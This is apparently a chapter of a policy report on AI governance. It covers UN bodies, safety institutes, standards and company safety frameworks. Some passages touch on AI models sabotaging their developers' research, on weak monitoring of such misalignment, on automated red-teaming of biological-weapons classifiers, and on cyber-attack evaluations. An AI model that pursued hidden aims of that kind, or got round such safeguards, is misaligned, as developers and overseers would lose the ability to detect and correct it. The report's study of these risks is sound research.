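The United Nations has set up a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments agreed to create both in 2024. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote that August.

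The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can have at most two members each. The panel's main task is to write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI, so they leave out the area where rivalry between states is strongest. The resolution asks the UN to support them from existing resources and voluntary donations.

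The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

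The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process may lead than as a literal claim, since neither body can regulate anything. The resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, to hold talks between governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a wider UN review, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. A government that opposes any global rules therefore has some reason to resist early.

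The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also notes that policymakers need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

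The same person now heads two international scientific reports on AI. The UN's report has a wider scope, including child safety, culture and human rights, and a formal audience of 193 member states. The older one concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks. The overlap could waste experts' time, though a shared chair should make it easier for the two groups to avoid contradicting each other by accident. Sharing a chair also means that much international coordination depends on one scientist.

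The first full session of the dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs wrote a summary instead of having governments negotiate a declaration, so no government could veto the text, but it commits nobody. The co-chairs saw convergence on four points, all of which a frontier developer could accept without changing a product. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI has great promise if countries weigh it against the risks; gaps in computing power and skills hold many countries back; human rights and children need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

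The dialogue may be more useful for practical work among countries not competing for the lead in AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Costa Rican suggestion for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would adopt shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents, so that a developer could show compliance in several countries without repeating every test. Chatham House says the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

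### The G7 code, a treaty and two rival groups

Smaller groups have gone somewhat further. In October 2023 the G7 issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, the main result of its Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare them from one year to the next. But the developers report on themselves, nobody inspects the models to verify the answers, and a company that would look bad can decline to take part.

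The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and this had not happened a year after it opened. Even in countries that ratify it, the convention is a weak restraint on frontier developers. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but for other companies each government may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". National security activities are exempt.

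China has promoted a more universal approach. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented WAICO as a way to share AI's benefits, especially with developing countries, and did not propose giving it powers to inspect or license developers. China also supports the UN process. At Geneva its ambassador, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" and said that countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

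The United States has responded with a group it leads, Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain. Two weeks before the Geneva meeting, it presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". By August, Chatham House was describing both Pax Silica and WAICO as groupings that the UN dialogue could not compete with. So the US government does make international declarations about AI, but it prefers to make them with partners it has chosen and on subjects other than restricting AI.

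### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, have also begun to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. According to China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

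The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would be an important commitment, and it would cover military uses of AI, which the UN bodies must leave alone. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Without a text, neither side can point to a breach, and the two may already disagree about what they promised. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, which the White House put in writing, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

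Unwritten limits can still hold for a time, as they did in the Korean War. The incident channel may be more valuable than the guardrails, since each government has a selfish reason to use it in an emergency, whatever it thinks of the other. For now, these talks are weak evidence against the Leviathan argument because they show only that rivals are willing to discuss restraint.

### What reached the developers

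None of the four summit declarations obliges any government to make a developer do anything. The summits' clearest influence on company conduct came through a separate document, the safety commitments that 16 AI companies signed at Seoul. CSIS found that many of the signatories had complied by the time of the Paris summit, though none of them presented its safety framework there, and they used the stage to show new products instead. Not every framework can be credited to the pledge, since the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* acknowledged that some developers might already have published one. The pledge probably sped up some of the others by setting a public deadline, a modest added effect that came more from the companies' promises than from the governments'.

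The scientific reports serve a different purpose by giving officials in countries without their own AI laboratories a reliable account of what the models can do and how they might fail. A government can hardly write sensible rules without such an account. There is no good evidence yet that either report has led a developer to delay or change a model. Any such effect would most likely come through lawmakers who use the findings.

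The early summits also helped governments gain access to AI models. Britain set up its safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the UK government noted that other countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, had done the same by the Seoul summit. Unlike a declaration, such an institute can find a dangerous flaw in a model before release and tell the developer.

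## Safety institutes and technical standards

A safety institute that finds a problem with a model can usually do no more than tell the developer. Few institutes can demand to see a model or stop its release, so they depend on what developers agree to show them. Technical standards also depend on companies' cooperation. They describe how to manage or measure the risks of AI, and a company can ignore them until a law, a customer or an insurer gives it a reason to follow them.

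### How a government tests a model

Developers choose whether to take part in testing before release and negotiate the terms, usually in a one-off confidential contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers can substantially influence when outsiders test, what they test and what they publish.

The agreement also determines what the testers may see. Most outside evaluators get black-box access: they send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer would. A few government institutes have seen more, including internal company documents and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). White-box access, which lets testers examine the model's inner workings, was still rare at the end of 2025.

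After its tests, the institute reports to the developer, ideally early enough for the developer to fix problems before launch. It may then publish its results, without the details that would help an attacker. The company decides whether to release the system. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had no power to order developers to hold back a system, so he asked them to. In October 2026 he told them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

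### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Within six days of the announcement, the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test.

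In the first kind, called capture the flag, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the harder tasks, the institute averaged the results of five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These tasks test single skills, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

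Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can finish The Last Ones, but they give only a rough idea of how often, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, which the institute tested a month later, finished it six times in ten. That difference could easily be luck. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, which is a clearer sign of progress.

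The test could have overstated the danger, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access. But the test could also have understated what the model can do, since its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit.

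It is hard to credit this test with restraining Anthropic, which had already decided against a general release when it announced the model. Early findings may have influenced that decision, but the institute did not mention this in its published account. The test's effect on defenders is clearer. Two days after the results came out, the British government wrote to business leaders about the threat and how to respond to it (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

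### Four institutes compared

The institutes differ widely in funding and powers. The American institute, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Institute | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Directorate of a government department | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | Technical experts can earn double a normal civil service salary | Voluntary, including before release |
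| US CAISSI | Unit of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year | No permanent head, and several departures | Voluntary, including before release |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | Includes €9 million for outside model evaluations | Technology specialists on yearly contracts, for six years at most | Can demand it by law |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Hosted by a research centre at Nanyang Technological University | The host centre started with S$50 million in 2022 | University researchers | Voluntary |

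The United States is home to most of the leading developers, yet its institute has about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the US institute hired a director, whom the government fired within days. His replacement resigned a few months later. By August the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress was asking why.

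A White House executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The voluntary framework for these tests was ready in August and covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published it a month later. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the government tested for, or what it would do about a bad result.

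In October the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

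The British institute has the better record on openness. It is also part of the government, but in November 2026 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The letter added that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The extra £120 million announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) will pay for more testing and work on technical standards.

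However well funded it is, the institute still depends on goodwill. The Cabinet Office said in October that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that Britain's access may now depend on the US government as well as on the companies.

Farrell, who works on EU policy at the think tank Pour Demain, wants to combine British expertise with European powers. The EU's AI Office has legal authority, but he notes that in April 2026 it still had no lead scientific adviser, after looking for one since late 2024. Even the EU lets companies release general-purpose models without prior approval. It requires an assessment before a company sells AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, and Farrell would extend that approach to the most capable models.

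Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But by the time an institute can download a published model, it is too late to prevent the release or recall the copies.

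### The international network

Ten of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, one for each member: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its new name at a meeting in San Diego, where the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's notice *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

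The network's most substantial published work is a series of joint tests. The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. Nine of the ten members took part, and the published list of participants does not include the United States. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the results.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better of the two models behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. An earlier exercise on ordinary conversation produced pass rates of around 99%. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for chat work much less well for agents.

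The exercise also tested whether one AI model can grade another. The grades from two judge models differed from human grades in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on these models to save time would therefore tend to miss unsafe behaviour.

Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests on two other models. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped these models, whereas Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. The two models also encountered faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so the test setup may have caused some of those failures. A government that based a rule on a test score would need to know how the token budget and such faults affected it.

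The network has since turned these lessons into its first best-practice document, completed when members met in Seoul in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document explains how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. This is the kind of adjustment between independent centres that a polycentric order needs, but it puts little direct pressure on developers. The joint exercise did not name the models it tested, so no company had to answer for a poor result.

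### Can invited evaluators be independent?

Outside evaluators, public and private, depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, which Brundage and colleagues see as a conflict of interest. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI evaluators face a similar risk, since a developer they embarrass can decline to invite them back.

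They also find that most tests assess a system at a single point in time. A developer may later update the system without letting the testers examine it again. Few outsiders examine the company itself, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally.

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits with four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They also want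 to find ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies being audited.

Defenders of voluntary access can reply that, as Brundage and colleagues themselves report, British and American tests before release have already found safety problems, which developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues also draw on penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to attack their computer systems. Those experts can be adversarial and still cooperate with the client on repairs. A developer that feared punishment might show testers only the minimum.

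The reply is convincing for flaws that a developer can fix and still launch, because both sides want the same thing. It is much weaker where the right response would be to cancel a profitable product, because the developer then has a reason to narrow the next test or refuse it. Voluntary testing also doesn't reach developers that never agree to it. Brundage and colleagues warn that partial participation would burden the responsible companies and leave the public exposed to the rest. Their warning is close to the Leviathan argument's point about the lone defector.

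Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditors under public supervision, arguing that most governments struggle to hire and keep experts. Several members of the group work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain from a larger market. CAISSI's troubles support their view, but the British institute is fairly strong evidence against it. CAISSI also shows that a public tester needs to be independent of politicians as well as companies.

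The United States has begun to rely on private oversight. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and on 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If the companies choose and pay these auditors, the arrangement will have the weakness Brundage and colleagues most want to avoid.

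### Who writes the standards

Auditors need a standard to audit against, and the main international one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, under which an organisation adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, checks its own work and corrects what goes wrong. An outside certifier can then confirm that the system meets the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

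Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is limited evidence of safety, because the standard leaves each organisation to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and contains no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Two developers with very different tolerance for risk could therefore both be certified.

A joint committee of the two bodies drafted it. The committee's members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. They nominate the experts who write the drafts, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The experts are mostly volunteers whose employers cover their time, so large companies can afford to send more of them than charities or small firms can.

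In a 2020 law, Congress asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to produce a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST staff wrote the text themselves after workshops and two rounds of public comment, and published it in January 2023. Of the framework's four functions, "govern" covers responsibilities and culture, "map" identifies a system's context and risks, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" decides what to do about them. NIST does not certify that anyone follows the framework.

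European standards have a more direct link to law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. National delegations send experts to the two bodies' joint committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Some company involvement is unavoidable because companies know how the systems work, but it lets them help decide how demanding the law will be in practice.

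### How a voluntary standard gains force

In the EU, a company that follows a standard the Commission has formally accepted gets a presumption of conformity. Regulators assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The company may try to prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually safer and cheaper.

American states use lighter incentives to follow standards. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not require any particular standard. Texas offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

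Customers can have a similar effect without any new law. A government department or bank may refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require audits of frontier developers, and they expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. In a negligence case, a court may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. This pressure is strongest on developers that want cautious customers and weakest on those that give their models away.

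### The late European standards

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, including small drafting groups and permission to skip a final vote. At that point companies still lacked the standards that would explain how to comply with the rules for most high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026.

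The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to postpone those rules, giving the missing standards as a main reason. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring would have until December 2027 at the latest, and AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Slow work by committees with many industry members had thus become an argument for delaying a binding law, and companies that disliked the law had little reason to hurry.

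The delay has a limited effect on frontier developers because the late standards cover high-risk uses of AI. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and no finished European standard sets out how to meet those either. Britain hopes to fill part of this gap internationally. Its institute will publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. The government has asked companies to work with the institute on the standards, but it has not said who would enforce them.

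## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

Frontier AI developers wrote rules for themselves before standards were finished. Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did so in May 2024.

Most frameworks list capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, usually including help with biological or chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. For each capability, they set a threshold at which the danger becomes serious. The developer tests its models and, if one reaches a threshold, adds safeguards against its misuse and theft. Executives decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

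### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons shows how the parts fit together. Under the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches it if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The route from test to safeguard runs like this:

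1. Anthropic tests the model. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave people up to two days to plan how to obtain biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%.
2. The company judges what the result means. It did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it acted as if the model had.
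3. It turns on a package of safeguards called ASL-3. This includes classifiers (separate AI systems that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones), rewards for outsiders who find ways round them, and tighter security.
4. It keeps the safeguards for later models. The current policy promises to "maintain or improve on" them.
5. Every three to six months, staff assess the remaining risk in a Risk Report. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They need the board's approval only if their case depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

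Safeguards have proved harder to keep running than to switch on. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company deserves some credit for publishing this, but outsiders had no obvious way to discover the gap, and for most of a year the company provided less protection than it had promised in writing.

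The policy no longer specifies in advance which test result would count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet give that much detail, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Its threshold for automated AI research shows the difficulty. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding test because one year must contain two years' progress. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

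In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not apply if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall rate of progress unchanged. This is a sensible way to define runaway growth, but it also means that AI could do much of the company's research without triggering the strongest safeguards.

### The Seoul commitments

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

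Ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by the end of the Paris summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. A March 2025 list of published frameworks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. xAI had published only a draft. It promised a revised version within three months but did not finish it until August.

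The pledge can account for at most seven of the ten frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when they signed. Six of those seven appeared in February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. The six companies that missed the deadline seem to have suffered no penalty.

Publishing a document was also the easiest part of the pledge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a full safety report. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no institution was responsible for deciding who was right.

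### Measuring compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed study of an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). Wang and colleagues broke each commitment into specific actions and credited a company only for those it had publicly disclosed taking.

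OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores measure what outsiders can confirm, so a company that acts in secret scores the same as one that does nothing. Some of the 11 may have protected their models but had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private.

Other ratings judge the quality of the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues (2025), at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the December 2025 edition of a broader index by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators of policy and conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google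 DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that exceeds human abilities.

These numbers are not comparable. A company could do everything its framework requires and still score 20% with SaferAI, because the framework requires so little. Expert panels also have to choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Future of Life Institute has strong views on what safe development looks like. Even so, raters with different methods all found large gaps at the best companies. None of the ratings can measure what a developer would give up for safety when a rival is ahead.

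### Promises that depend on rivals

Several AI companies say that competition may lead them to change their frameworks. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change, and would make it only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met those last two conditions. Google DeepMind's framework describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them.

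Anthropic's policy has changed the most, and its successive versions show how a promise can weaken.

| Version | On pausing | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind | Restrictions loosen only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
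| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing", with a promise to delay only in two situations | Anthropic "cannot commit to following" its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally |

The 2023 wording on pausing comes from PC Gamer's report on the change, and the 2025 wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

Most of the early revisions were small. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it missed some of its own requirements in the first year. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard so that the standard no longer required protection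 against sophisticated insiders. Each change had a reasonable explanation and also made the policy easier to keep.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, was a much bigger change because it removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

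Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. In the company's defence, every version had some escape clause, and a public revision is better than a quiet breach. But the original clause was for emergencies, and by Anthropic's account there was no emergency. Anthropic gave up the promise before rivals had seriously tested it. The new text is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed and which has no exception for rivals.

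The two remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay as needed to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for safety.

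This kind of reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a prisoners' dilemma. But neither promise applies if several developers are close together and just one of them is careless, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all safe. The Leviathan argument is about this case, and Anthropic's own answer is fairly close to Hobbes's. It says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

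Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but it will grade its progress publicly. It has met at least one early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, the company had built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons classifiers. The system was meant to match or outperform all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined, and the company had been only moderately confident of success when it started. The work was useful, but it did not require Anthropic to hold back a model.

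### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

The Risk Reports have given outsiders more to examine than the old policy did. METR published its first review of the August 2026 report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own, for instance by sabotaging the company's research. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

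Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

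The reason for the rating matters more than the rating itself, because limited capability protects the public only until a developer builds a more capable model, which every frontier developer is trying to do. A safety framework is meant to keep the risk low after that, and the review found little evidence that Anthropic could yet do so.

The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

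METR had much better access for its next two publications, in November, on the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

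Anthropic appears to have done more here than its policy requires, since the policy makes outside review compulsory only in narrow circumstances, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. The redactions reveal a problem with the policy's promises about competitors, which depend on developers being able to see that their rivals are safe. If each company hides its most informative evidence from the others, they may never have the proof they need to hold back together. An auditor they all trusted could help, which is one of the better arguments for the system Brundage and colleagues propose.

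### Publicity or restraint?

The case that frameworks are mostly public relations has become stronger since 2023. Companies write, interpret and change the rules themselves, and the best-known promise to pause was dropped before its first hard test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. They include the dropped promise, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

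Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing decisions that he said were good for safety but commercially costly. They include strict filters on biology questions, support for California's law on frontier AI, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic substantially, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases. A company that gives up revenue for mixed reasons is still doing more than it would need to for publicity, but it is much harder to say how far the framework was responsible for these decisions.

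The most recent case has the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it follows human intentions and values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had delayed the model's training and was moving more than 100 staff, including senior leaders, from building models to safety work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the release. This difference matters because a company that delays only the release can keep using the new model internally, including for research on its successor.

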